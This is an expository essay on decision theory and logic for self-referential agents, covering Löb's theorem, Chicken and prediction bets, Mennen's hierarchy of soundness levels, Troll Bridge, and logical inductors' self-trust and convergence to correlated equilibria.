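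The LessWrong post *On decision-prediction fixed points* argues for choosing flattering beliefs. By Löb's theorem, an agent that accepts "if I come to believe this, it will be true" will come to believe it. An agent may have many such beliefs to choose from, and the post recommends "the most productive ones". Its example is self-confidence, since people who think they can improve may put in the effort that makes them improve.

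This advice is reasonable when holding the belief makes it true. If an agent acts on the belief "the other driver will swerve", a driver who predicts this will swerve. But if both drivers hold that belief, both are wrong. In the bet, an agent that acts on the belief "my opponent predicted refusal" leads the opponent to predict acceptance, which makes the belief false.

Proof-based players such as the CarefulBots in *Modal Chicken* avoid the crash because they do not assume that a favourable proof exists. The self-trusting driver acts as if it had found such a proof, even though it never searched for one.

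### Exploitation and mutual loss

The self-trusting agent does badly in both games, but its opponent benefits only in the bet. If the opponent forecast by tossing a coin, the agent would accept the bet and break even on average. The whole $10 a round therefore comes from the opponent's knowledge of how the agent decides, and the opponent would want the agent to keep deciding that way.

Neither driver gains from the crash in Chicken. Each would prefer the other to use a different rule, since a driver who goes straight gets 4 if the other swerves and 0 if they crash. If either driver predicted the other and responded, they would not crash and the predicted driver would get 4, so the loss does not come from being predicted.

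A self-trusting driver is still exploitable in the strict sense, because a rival who knows its rule can cause the crash by going straight. But going straight lowers the rival's own payoff by 1. The rival can't recover this in later rounds by teaching the agent to swerve, because crashes, like lost bets, don't change the agent's scores. Only a rival with a reason outside the game to harm the agent would go straight.

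### What precommitment changes

A player that fixes its move in advance no longer applies the conditioned score when it is time to move. In the table below, each player that precommits chooses the move that is best for it given how the other will respond. Any player that doesn't precommit decides as before, but takes account of any commitment it can see. Payoffs list the agent's first, then the opponent's.

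| Who precommits | The bet | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Agent accepts: −$10, +$10 | Both go straight: 0, 0 |
| Agent, unseen | Agent refuses: $0, $0 | Agent swerves: 1, 4 |
| Agent, in plain view | Agent refuses: $0, $0 | Agent goes straight: 4, 1 |
| Opponent, in plain view | Opponent predicts acceptance, agent refuses: $0, $0 | Opponent goes straight: 1, 4 |
| Both, neither seeing the other | Agent refuses: $0, $0 | Both go straight: 0, 0 |

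A commitment by either side prevents the agent's loss in the bet. The agent can commit to refusing without showing its commitment, because refusing pays $0 whatever the opponent forecast. If the opponent commits by showing its forecast, it gives up its profit. Once the agent knows that the opponent predicted acceptance, accepting cannot be correct, so the agent refuses.

In Chicken, the agent's best commitment depends on whether the opponent can see it. A self-trusting opponent goes straight regardless of a commitment it can't see, so the agent does better to swerve, for a payoff of 1. If the opponent can see the commitment, committing to go straight gives the agent a payoff of 4.

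Duclaux and colleagues model degrees of transparency by giving each program a belief about its opponent's program. With full transparency, the belief identifies the opponent's program exactly. With none, the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, so choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the original game. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, equilibria could sustain more cooperation when transparency was greater.

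In the last row, the drivers crash again because each has committed to going straight, which would have won if the other had been watching. If both committed to swerving, each would get 3, but each would then rather have committed to going straight. So each driver has a reason to commit before the other does, even if it has not finished reasoning.

The agent also has to choose a commitment, and a self-trusting agent may choose the wrong one. If it knows that the opponent will see the commitment before making a forecast, it can't treat the forecast as fixed. It can then work out that committing to accept will lose $10 and committing to refuse will lose nothing. But if the opponent has already made its forecast from an earlier copy of the agent's code, the agent treats the forecast as fixed, calculates that committing to accept will gain $10, and binds itself to the losing action.

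The rows in which the opponent commits also assume that the agent is certain of what it sees. If the other driver throws a steering wheel out of the window, the agent might think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the wheel was a spare and the driver will swerve. Going straight is correct only in that case, where it has a payoff of 4, so its conditioned score is still 4. Swerving still scores 1. The self-trusting agent therefore goes straight and almost certainly crashes, even though the ordinary scores are 0.004 for going straight and 1.002 for swerving.

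This makes a self-trusting player very hard to bluff, but it also means the player can't yield to a real commitment unless it is certain the commitment is real. The bet has the same weakness, because accepting scores +$10 again if the agent assigns any probability to having misread the forecast. A designer could have the agent treat sufficiently strong evidence as certain, but the agent's behaviour would then change abruptly at the chosen threshold.

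### Can rational players all have correct beliefs?

In the bet, the agent's choice cannot be sound if the opponent predicts it accurately. If the opponent correctly predicted that the agent would accept, refusing would have been better, and if it correctly predicted that the agent would refuse, accepting would have paid $10. A self-trusting agent that faces an accurate predictor is therefore conditioning on something that cannot happen.

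Gibbard makes a related point with two robots that play *ampeh*, a Ghanaian game in which two girls clap and then each jump onto one foot. One player tries to land on the same foot as the other player, who tries to avoid a match. Either robot would succeed if it could predict the other in time. They can't both succeed, so at least one of them is too weak a reasoner to make that prediction, even though it can read the other's full program. Gibbard takes the argument from David Lewis and Jane Richardson and concludes that no algorithm is ideally powerful.

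If both robots were self-trusting, each would count landing on either foot as a win. For the robot that wants a match, landing on the left foot is correct only if the other robot does too, and the same goes for the right. Since it assumes its choice will be correct, it expects a match either way. The robot that wants to avoid a match reasons similarly and expects a mismatch, so one of them must lose.

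The robots' problem depends on their being deterministic. John Nash proved that if players may randomise, every finite game has an equilibrium, in which each player's probabilities are a best reply to the other's. In ampeh, each robot would choose each foot half the time. Chicken has equilibria even without randomising, in which one driver goes straight, the other swerves, and each is right about the other. Rational players can therefore have correct beliefs about each other's strategies in every finite game. Game theorists have found an impossibility, but it concerns what players can *assume* about each other.

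The usual conditions for equilibrium between two players are that each knows the other is rational and knows what the other expects. Economists have long considered the second condition a strong assumption. Bastianello and Ismail, in *Rationality and correctness in n-player games* (2022), replace it with a "mutual assumption of rationality and correctness". They prove that this assumption holds in every two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, but not in all games.

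On a natural reading, a player who assumes that its opponent is rational and correct expects the best reply to whatever strategy it picks. In ampeh, each robot would then choose left and right equally often, since its opponent could exploit any other mix. These strategies are best replies to each other, so both robots' assumptions are correct.

The assumption fails in Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Each gets 2 if they meet at their own favourite, 1 if they meet at the other's, and nothing if they go to different events. Each expects the other to foresee their choice and come along, so each goes to their own favourite and spends the evening alone. In Chicken, two self-trusting drivers crash for the same reason, and on this reading the theorem covers that crash.

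It does not cover the bet, where one side's gain is the other's loss. By Bastianello and Ismail's first result, the two players can therefore each consistently assume that the other is rational and correct. An agent that makes this assumption refuses the bet. The opponent announces that it predicted acceptance, now to deter the agent rather than as a sincere forecast, and neither side wins anything. The self-trusting agent loses $10 in the same game because it assumes that it is itself correct and doesn't consider what a competent opponent would do.

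Gibbard suggests a solution for games like ampeh. The argument that rational players must foresee each other's moves assumes that a player's situation and rationality determine a single choice. If the correct theory of rationality allowed several choices in the same situation, someone could know the theory, and know that the other player follows it, without knowing what that player will do. A driver in Chicken could then no longer conclude that the other driver expects a move just because it is rational. Gibbard admits that he does not know how to work out such a theory satisfactorily.

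## 2017: committing to a weaker theory so that others can trust the result

An agent that reasons in PA cannot prove that a predictor's stronger theory is consistent, however long it thinks. The predictor can help by giving up the part of its theory that the agent has no reason to trust. Mennen developed this idea in a post on making one's reasoning "legible" to other agents. The post is listed under 3 December 2017 in the archive of GreaterWrong (2017), an alternative site for reading LessWrong.

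### Reasoning that another agent can rely on

Mennen considers two agents, A1 and A2. A1 reasons in a sound theory T1, which proves that A2's theory T2 is sound. A1 can therefore rely on anything that A2 proves, but A2 cannot rely on A1 in this way, for the same reason that PA cannot prove ZFC consistent. In *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) point out that Gödel's theorem also rules out a longer circle of consistent theories in which each proves the next one consistent.

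If A1 wants A2 to use its results, it can restrict itself to a weaker theory T3 that T2 proves sound. Suppose A1 normally reasons in ZFC, A2 reasons in PA plus the assumption that PA is sound, and T3 is PA. When A1 announces a claim C, A2 can argue as follows:

1. A1 announces only what it has proved in PA.
2. A1 has announced C, so PA proves C.
3. PA is sound, so C is true.

A2 must establish step 1, but it does not need to see the proof, which may have taken far more computing time than A2 has. Mennen suggests that A1 decide to restrict itself quickly enough for A2 to simulate the decision. If A2 can run the first million steps of A1's program, it can see A1 give up everything but PA by step 10,000, even if A1 then searches PA proofs for a trillion steps. But if A1 waits until step one billion to decide, A2 cannot tell which theory A1 used.

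A2 must also be able to see that the restriction is binding, meaning that the rest of A1's program searches for PA proofs and never returns to ZFC. A1 has then made a *logical commitment*, a precommitment that others can verify by reasoning about its program, without any physical signal. A1 can use all of ZFC in deciding to restrict itself, because A2 only has to observe the decision, not agree with the reasons for it.

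By committing to PA, A1 loses any result that needs more than PA. Two agents of equal strength could make the same commitment in order to rely on each other. If both reason in ZFC, neither can prove the other sound, but both can prove PA sound and restrict themselves to it.

### Levels of soundness

Mennen arranges theories in a hierarchy. The base is a theory T, such as PA, and each later theory adds the soundness of all the earlier ones:

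- T+0 is T.
- T+1 is T with axioms for the soundness of T+0.
- T+2 is T with axioms for the soundness of T+0 and T+1.
- T+ω comes after all the finite levels and has axioms for the soundness of every one of them.
- T+(ω+1) also has axioms for the soundness of T+ω, and so on.

Mathematicians call these labels *ordinals*. Mennen uses only ordinals that a program can compute with.

With PA as the base, T+1 is stronger than the PA+1 that PrudentBot uses, since PA+1 adds only the consistency of PA. The soundness axioms form a schema, which Łełyk and Walsh state with one axiom for each formula P: "for every number n, if T proves P(n), then P(n)". A single sentence is enough for claims up to some fixed logical complexity, and this is often all an agent needs, for instance when it wants to rely on another agent's proofs that certain actions are safe.

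An agent that moves down a level also loses some ordinary mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree, and after the nth cut the tree grows n new copies of the damaged branch. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that the player always wins eventually, and that PA cannot prove this. PA can prove it for hydras of any one height, and can also prove that such a proof exists for every height. If we also assume that PA is sound, it follows that the player beats every hydra. Taking T to be PA, T+1 therefore proves a theorem about trees that T does not.

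### A long line of successors

Mennen's first application is an agent that designs its own successor and wants a proof that the successor will reason soundly. No consistent theory can prove its own soundness, so the agent gives the successor a theory at a lower level. An agent at level 5 can prove T+4 sound, so it can trust a successor at level 4. T+5 also has axioms for the soundness of T+3, so the agent can trust that successor's own successor at level 3, and so on down to T+0, where there is no lower level for another successor.

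An agent that starts at an infinite level can postpone deciding how long its line of successors will be. At level ω, it can give its successor any finite level, say a trillion, and only that choice limits the number of generations. From level ω+100, the line can go down one level at a time for 100 generations before an agent has to choose a finite level. At level ω+ω, the agent can also choose how long to postpone that choice, because it can give its successor level ω+n for any finite n. Higher ordinals allow further rounds of postponement.

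The lines can be extremely long even though each new level is easy to compute. Every hydra corresponds to an ordinal, and every cut produces a hydra with a smaller ordinal, so the agents could find their levels by playing the game. If the player always clears away new growth first, a hydra that starts as three segments joined end to end dies after 37 cuts. If it starts with four, the number of cuts is too large for anyone to write out in decimal.

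Yet every line ends, because no sequence of ordinals can go down forever. The first step down from any ordinal lands on a smaller one, so if every descent from the smaller ordinals is finite, every descent from the original is also finite, being only one step longer. This argument applies to 0, 1, 2 and every later ordinal in turn. Mennen doesn't consider this limit a serious obstacle, since a designer can make the line as long as needed.

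Whether some other hierarchy could go on forever depends on what each agent has to prove about the next. If a proof of consistency is enough, it can. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes such a chain, the result of work with Paul Christiano. Theory n in the chain is PA plus one axiom: "if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then theory n+1 is consistent." PA can check any particular number, so as long as ZFC is consistent, each theory proves that the next one is consistent. It is less obvious that the theories are consistent themselves:

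1. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction. The extra axiom of theory n then has a false "if" part, so it adds nothing and theory n is equivalent to PA.
2. Theory n−1 is therefore equivalent to PA plus the consistency of PA. Theory n−2 adds the consistency of *that* theory to PA, and so on back to theory 0. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent.
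3. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, theory 0 is consistent", or equivalently "if theory 0 is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".
4. If theory 0 really were inconsistent, ZFC could check the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, theory 0 is too.

The later theories must also be consistent. If theory n+1 contained a contradiction, theory n would prove that it did, while also proving that theory n+1 is consistent. Every extra axiom is therefore true, and all the theories are sound.

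An agent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can trust the successor's proofs that something will *never* happen. If such a claim were false, the event would happen at some specific time, and the successor's theory could verify this and contradict itself. Fallenstein gives the example of the goal "do not destroy the world". Fallenstein adds that from some point in the chain onwards, the theories all have the same strength by a standard measure. The agents therefore would not keep losing mathematical power as they do in Mennen's hierarchy.

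No program can list an endless chain of sound theories that extend PA and each prove the next one sound. This follows from a theorem of Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh about *2-consistency*, which Łełyk and Walsh recall. A theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false claim of the form "for every x there is a y such that, for all z, ...", where a program can check what follows for any given x, y and z. The theorem is that no program can list an infinite sequence of 2-consistent theories that extend PA, each of which proves the next 2-consistent. The chain of sound theories would be such a sequence, because soundness implies 2-consistency. If agents are programs and write their successors without outside input, a program could list their theories, so the limit on Mennen's lines is not specific to the hierarchy. Łełyk and Walsh do construct infinite chains for 2-consistency, but they need definitions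 that no program can carry out.

Each theory in an endless chain can prove the next one sound if the theories are unsound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had found such a chain earlier in 2013. Its theories are consistent but prove false statements, so an agent's proof that its successor is sound would give little reason to trust the successor.

### Notes to a later self

An agent whose level falls over time also has trouble trusting its own earlier proofs. Suppose it proved something at level 5 and wrote down the result. At level 3, it knows that it once proved the result, but it can no longer prove that T+5 is sound, so it seems to have to prove everything again after each step.

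In Mennen's remedy, the agent tags each note with a level at which it checked the contents. A later self can accept the note without a new proof if the tag is *below* its own level, because its theory then has axioms for the soundness of the tagged theory. As in the arrangement between A1 and A2, the agent restricts itself so that a weaker reader can trust the note, but here it does so one note at a time.

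For example, an agent whose base theory is PA might reason at level 5 at step 0, level 3 at step 1 and level 1 at step 2. At step 0 it writes four notes, each with the lowest tag it can justify.

| Note written at step 0 | Tag | At step 1 (level 3) | At step 2 (level 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain large number is prime | 0 | accepts it | accepts it |
| The player beats every hydra | 1 | accepts it | has to prove it again |
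| Any action I prove safe at step 2 is safe | 2 | accepts it | cannot accept it |
| Any action I prove safe at step 1 is safe | 4 | cannot accept it | cannot accept it |

The note about primes involves only a finite calculation, so PA is enough. The hydra note needs T+1. At step 2 the agent is at level 1 and could prove the hydra theorem from scratch, but it cannot rely on the note, because that would mean trusting its own current theory.

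The notes about safe actions are claims about the soundness of a later self. At step 2 the agent will reason in T+1, and establishing its soundness then takes T+2, so the note gets tag 2. The agent can use this note at step 1, when it is at level 3, but it cannot use the corresponding note about step 1, which needs T+4. An agent can tell an intermediate self that a later self at level a is sound only if the intermediate self is at level a+2 or higher. Level 3 is just enough here, but if the agent had gone from level 5 to level 2 and then to level 1, it could not have used the note at step 1. Leaving gaps between levels solves this, and Mennen calls the requirement very weak.

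If the agent took one more step, to level 0, it could not accept even the note about primes, because no tag is below 0. It could still repeat the calculation itself.

A tag is useful only if the later self knows that the earlier program attached tags only after checking a proof at that level, and that nobody has changed the memory since. The hierarchy doesn't establish either fact, so the agent has to learn them by examining its old code and its storage.

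### The predictor's side of Agent Simulates Predictor

Mennen also applies the idea to Agent Simulates Predictor. Most attempts to solve this problem change how the agent decides, whereas here the predictor changes how it predicts. Suppose the predictor normally reasons in ZFC and the agent reasons in PA. PA cannot prove itself sound, but it can prove the soundness of any theory that uses only finitely many of its axioms. A small set of these is enough to follow the run of a program. The two parties can then proceed as follows:

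1. The predictor restricts itself to such a small theory for the purpose of this forecast. It will run the agent's program and forecast that the agent will do the same thing when it runs for real.
2. The agent simulates the predictor up to this point and stops.
3. The agent can prove the predictor's restricted theory sound, so it concludes that the forecast will match its own choice. One-boxing will pay $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000.
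4. The agent one-boxes. The predictor, which has run the same program, has forecast this and filled the opaque box.

In *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, the agent gets the million only when its own theory proves the predictor's theory consistent. Here the predictor starts with the stronger theory, ZFC, and gives up all but a small part of PA, which the agent can prove consistent in PA. A binding commitment can therefore rely on the other party trusting a weaker theory, and no agent has to trust its own full theory or prove ZFC consistent.

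The agent has to stop simulating in step 2, before the predictor runs the agent. Otherwise, it would have to simulate itself simulating the predictor, without end. Stopping also keeps it from learning the forecast, so it never treats the contents of the box as fixed.

Computing power still matters, because the predictor can run the agent only if the agent decides quickly. Mennen thinks this is not a serious obstacle, since an agent with a lot of computing power doesn't have to use it all. But Slepnev had earlier raised the difficulty that an agent still searching for a proof does not know it will finish early. A fixed limit in the agent's code would deal with this, because the agent could then prove that it will stop in time, provided the limit is within what the predictor can run. However, the designer would have to choose the limit without knowing which predictors the agent will meet.

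Mennen's solution also changes the puzzle, because its predictor runs the agent's program from start to finish, as the predictor in an ordinary Newcomb's problem might, while Drescher's does not run the agent. The proposal therefore doesn't help a predictor that is too weak to run the whole program.

### Predictors that do not want to be trusted

Newcomb's problem usually leaves the predictor's motives open. Mennen assumes that the predictor wants the agent to one-box and is using the money as an incentive, which gives it a reason to make its forecast easy to trust. A predictor that pays with its own money would have the opposite reason. It loses $1,000,000 if the agent trusts it and one-boxes, but only $1,000 if the agent distrusts it and two-boxes, so it saves $999,000 by keeping its full theory. The opponent in the $10 bet would not give up its advantage either.

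When the predictor makes no commitment, an agent that uses probabilities may still one-box because it considers the predictor's theory very likely to be sound. Mennen found in 2016 that this can fail if the agent trusts itself even more. The problem also remains for an agent that gives too low a probability to the soundness of a predictor that is in fact sound. Mennen regards the problem as somewhat unfair to such an agent, because it has to get good results from false beliefs. That is a reasonable excuse for the decision procedure, but it doesn't make the agent's doubts foolish, since a proof that would have removed them may be impossible in its theory.

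One reader of Mennen's post, who had long wanted something like this for Agent Simulates Predictor, asked how an agent could know when to use it, other than case by case, and whether it could easily find out that another agent elsewhere was using a more limited reasoning system. Mennen's proposal includes no such test, but the agent needs one because restricting itself means giving up results. It also has to know roughly what the other party can prove. If it picks too strong a theory, the other party cannot trust it, and if it picks a weaker theory than necessary, it gives up more results than it has to.

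Tags solve part of this problem. An agent can keep its full theory and tag each conclusion with the lowest level at which it has checked that conclusion. Readers can then accept the conclusions their own theories allow, so the agent does not need to know who they are. The predictor in Newcomb's problem cannot tag its forecast this way, because the agent has to see the restriction before the forecast exists. The predictor must therefore choose a theory early, while it still knows little about the agent it is trying to convince.

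## 2016 to 2025: how much an agent can trust itself

In Mennen's 2017 proposal, a predictor earns the agent's trust by giving up most of its own theory. No similar concession helps when the payoff depends on whether the agent's theory is consistent. The mathematician Sam Eisenstat constructed such a decision problem, and Abram Demski explained it in *Troll Bridge*, a post online by September 2019. The post illustrates the problem with a story, which Demski thought was probably someone else's, about an agent that loses because it trusts itself too little.

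### Troll Bridge

An agent wants to cross a river. It can use a bridge or wade, which is less pleasant. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason. In the basic version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses it and PA is inconsistent.

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent crosses | +10 | −10 |
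| Agent takes the stream | 0 | 0 |

Hardly any mathematician doubts that PA is consistent, so an agent that walked across without thinking would almost certainly get 10.

Suppose instead that the agent crosses if PA proves "if the agent crosses, the payoff is +10", and otherwise takes the stream. This is a simplified proof-based UDT. Let P be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". PA proves P as follows:

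1. Suppose that PA proves P and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has found a PA proof that crossing pays +10. The payoff cannot be both +10 and −10, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
3. PA can also verify the agent's successful search, so it proves that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, and by Löb's theorem it proves P.

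If PA is consistent, it cannot also prove that crossing yields +10, because steps 2 and 3 would then produce a contradiction. The agent takes the stream and gets 0.

A reader of Demski's post gave a shorter version of the argument. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is safe, which means it has also proved that its own theory is consistent. Only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency, so if the agent crosses, the bridge will blow up.

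Limiting the length of the proofs the agent searches does not help. Eisenstat's original version, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has payoffs of 10 for a safe crossing, 0 for an unsafe one and 5 for staying off. If the agent searches proofs up to length n, the proof that crossing leads to the bad outcome has a length of only about log n. PA can also prove that crossing leads to the good outcome. That proof traces the agent's program to the end and confirms that it does not cross, so anything follows from the false assumption that it does. But this proof must be longer than n, or the agent would have found it and crossed.

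Eisenstat was arguing against a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant about what "would" happen if an agent did something it does not do. Garrabrant conjectured that the real consequence is the outcome with a short proof rather than the one with only a long proof. Here the short proof leads to the outcome that seems wrong.

### A stronger theory for the agent

If the agent reasons in PA+1, which has "PA is consistent" as an axiom, and the troll still checks only PA, the agent can prove that crossing yields +10, so it crosses and gets 10. If the troll checks PA+1 instead, the earlier argument applies with PA+1 in place of PA, and the agent takes the stream again. An agent that reasons in PA+2 would cross in that case, but not if the troll checked PA+2. In general, the agent crosses exactly when its own theory proves the consistency of the theory that the troll checks.

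An agent that conditions on its own soundness crosses and gets +10 in the basic version. It looks for a PA proof that crossing yields +10 *if PA is consistent*, which follows directly from the troll's rule. The same assumption lost this agent the million in Newcomb's problem. But searching PA for proofs that may assume PA's consistency amounts to searching PA+1, so a troll that checks PA+1 will stop this agent from crossing too.

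### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

Demski criticizes a proof-based agent for being certain that the bridge would have blown up if the agent had crossed, when it ought to be unsure, and for reasoning as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. He does not blame the agent for avoiding a bridge it cannot prove safe.

Eisenstat traces the error to the step from "the agent crosses" to "its search for a proof succeeded". The search causes the crossing, so this step reasons backwards from effect to cause. That is valid in logic, but it is not what we mean when we ask what would happen if the agent crossed. In a causal diagram, we answer that question by cutting the links between the action and its causes and following its effects. Eisenstat concedes that nobody has a good equivalent of this method for logical facts.

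Some supporters of proof-based decision theory told Demski that the agent is right to think it controls whether PA is consistent, which would make the problem unfair. A commenter argued that the agent's conclusion is correct, because an agent with this code would cross only if PA were inconsistent. Another agreed that anyone who saw the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but thought the agent itself should consider only the effects of crossing.

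Demski compared the agent to a chess player who sees a forced checkmate that begins by endangering the queen. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. Under questioning, Demski conceded that if a move looks poor for independent reasons, it is sensible to expect more poor moves after it. The reasoning is circular only when the expected later mistakes are the sole reason for thinking the move poor.

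The case against refusing to cross is stronger when the agent can weigh risks. Demski's second agent assigns probability zero to whatever its logic refutes, and takes the action with the higher expected payoff. If it is certain that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. This rule, a version of "playing chicken with the universe", keeps the expected payoffs well defined. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule.

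Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing yields −10. The agent then values crossing at −10, so it could cross only because of the special rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing yields −10 would therefore make its own conclusion true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent becomes certain that crossing is bad and takes the stream.

The agent refuses to cross however small the loss, because it assigns zero probability to crossing safely. If the loss from an explosion were only 0.000001, even a one-in-a-million chance of crossing safely would justify the risk. The excuse that the agent acts only on proofs is no longer available, and Demski considers its refusal an outright mistake.

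One reader objected that the argument depends on what the agent does by default. Demski answered that the troll's rule can change to match the agent's. Reversing the default creates a problem even without a troll. If an agent crosses unless PA proves "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10", PA proves this spurious counterfactual and the agent refuses to cross a safe bridge. Playing chicken with the universe prevents this, but the troll exploits that rule. Demski thinks abandoning it would be too drastic, because spurious proofs are a much more common danger than trolls.

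In the discussion, Demski defends a solution in which the agent learns from experience what crossing leads to. Its estimates would have to be right when it does cross, but they would not have to agree with everything it can deduce about crossing.

### Probabilities as market prices

Mennen's agent of May 2016 needed a source of probabilities for logical claims. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) supplied one later that year. Its *logical inductor* assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, while a slower process lists theorems one by one.

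The probabilities work like prices in a market. On day n, traders can buy or sell shares in a sentence φ at the price Pₙ(φ), and each share pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A trader here is any strategy that a reasonably fast program can generate ("reasonably fast" means in polynomial time). The inductor has to satisfy one condition: *no such trader can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount.*

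For example, about a tenth of the digits of π appear to be 7s. If the inductor kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, a trader could keep making money by selling that share for every n. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the condition. Each day their algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders and searches for prices at which the traders' combined orders could gain at most a tiny amount, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if the size of each order changes continuously with the prices. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that takes.

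A logical inductor based on PA learns to trust PA in a limited way. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, and for large n, the inductor is nearly certain by day n that PA has no contradiction of up to f(n) symbols. If ZFC is consistent, the inductor comes to trust it in the same way, although PA cannot prove ZFC consistent. But the probability it assigns to PA having no contradiction at all stays strictly between 0 and 1, even in the limit.

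### Self-trust without Löb's theorem

A logical inductor also trusts its own future beliefs. If it learned that it would later give φ a probability above p, it would now give φ a probability of at least about p. In rough symbols,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ allows for an error that shrinks to zero over time. Suppose the inductor currently considers φ unlikely. Asked how likely φ is if it will later be more than 95% confident of it, the inductor answers at least about 95%.

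The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "P_later(φ) > p" with a quantity I that is 0 when the later probability is p or less and rises continuously to 1 just above p. Counting φ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, the theorem states that

E_now[φ × I] ≳ p × E_now[I].

Dividing both sides by E_now[I] gives the rough version.

This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, which restricts what a theory can prove. The inductor's self-trust is a pattern in its prices and adds no axiom to PA, and even a price very close to $1 is not a proof.

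Self-reference still rules out the sharp version. Let φ be the sentence "my later probability for φ will be below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so an inductor that learned this should give φ a probability of 0, not 0.5. The gradual condition avoids the problem because the later probability ends up so close to 0.5 that no trader can tell which side it is on. The inductor gives φ a very low probability conditional on the later probability being *exactly* 0.5, but about one half conditional on it being extremely close to 0.5.

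The theorem is about beliefs, and the algorithm makes no decisions. Demski and colleagues take up the corresponding question for agents that do. They ask which of its own properties an agent would have no motive to change, and they call these properties "tiling". An agent could expect its later probabilities to be accurate and still want to replace the rule it will use to act on them.

### A bet that an inductor keeps losing

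We can work out how such beliefs affect decisions in the repeated bet where an agent that accepts wins $10 if the opponent predicted refusal and loses $10 if the opponent predicted acceptance. An agent that conditions on its own soundness accepts in every round. Suppose instead that the agent takes its probabilities from a logical inductor, learns the result of each round before the next, and faces an opponent that can compute its choice exactly.

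With the ordinary evidential score, the agent learns to refuse because it loses every round it accepts. If it kept believing it had a better than even chance of winning those rounds, a trader could bet against it each time and make unlimited profits.

An agent that uses the causal score treats the forecast as fixed, so it accepts when it gives a probability of at least one half to the sentence "the opponent predicted refusal". But the opponent predicts refusal exactly when that probability is below one half. The sentence therefore behaves like φ, and its probability converges to one half. Another of Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems shows that such probabilities are right on average when feedback is prompt, so the opponent predicts refusal in about half the rounds. In the other half the agent accepts and loses $10, for an average loss of $5 a round.

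The causal agent's probabilities are accurate on average, and no trader can make money from them, because none can predict whether the price will be above or below 50 cents. The opponent can, because it has enough computing power to calculate the exact price. So a stronger predictor can still exploit an agent's decisions even when no fast strategy can exploit its beliefs.

### Actions the agent never takes

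The evidential agent's estimates become less reliable once it stops accepting. It calculates its probability of winning, given that it accepts, by dividing the price of "I accept and win" by the price of "I accept". When it almost never accepts, both prices are tiny, so a small error in either can change the ratio greatly. Suppose the agent prices "I accept" at 0.1 cents and "I accept and win" at 0.06 cents, when the second price should be zero. Because of that 0.06-cent error, the agent gives itself a 60% chance of winning and values acceptance at +$2.

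A mistake can also last indefinitely if it makes a good action look bad. A trader can lower the estimated value of an action by betting that it will turn out badly. The bet is cancelled if the agent does something else, so if the low estimate leads the agent to avoid the action, the trader never loses money for being wrong.

The usual remedy is *exploration*, in which the agent takes a random action in a small fraction of rounds. This produces evidence about every action, but the evidence can mislead if the opponent foresees only the agent's deliberate choices. In the bet, an agent that normally refuses wins $10 whenever it accepts at random, because the opponent predicted refusal. Its estimate of the payoff from accepting rises until it accepts deliberately, and it then loses because the opponent predicted that choice.

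Exploration does not solve Troll Bridge either, because a troll can count random exploration as a bad reason and blow up the bridge when the agent explores. Demski says, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent with a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, getting +10 each time, until it discovers the Löb argument and stops crossing. An agent that learns only from rewards, without logical reasoning, could keep crossing forever if its initial estimate of the reward for crossing were high enough.

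### When inductors play each other

When two logical inductors play the same game repeatedly, each must learn about an opponent that is also learning. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, a post from 2018 or earlier, proves that their play converges, in a qualified sense, to correlated equilibria. In a *correlated equilibrium*, the players' moves may depend on a shared signal, and no player who knows its own part of the signal can gain by doing something else. A traffic light at a crossroads is the standard example.

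The proof adapts a 1997 argument about players whose forecasts are accurate on average:

1. Group the rounds by what a player predicted about the others' moves. Within each group, the player made the best reply to nearly the same prediction.
2. The inductor's predictions are accurate on average, so the others' actual moves in each group match the prediction.
3. Now pool all the groups in which the player chose a particular action. That action was a best reply in each group, so it is also a best reply to the pooled mixture of the others' moves.
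4. The same holds for every action and every player, which is the definition of a correlated equilibrium.

In Chicken, this allows a much better outcome than the crash between two self-trusting drivers. The post describes two inductors with opposite initial biases. The first has a trader that makes swerving look bad on even-numbered days, and the second has one that does so on odd-numbered days. The first learns that the second goes straight on odd days, so it swerves then, and the second likewise learns to swerve on even days. With the payoffs used earlier, each driver alternates between 4 and 1, averaging 2.5. The post calls this argument sketchy and doesn't prove that the pattern would arise.

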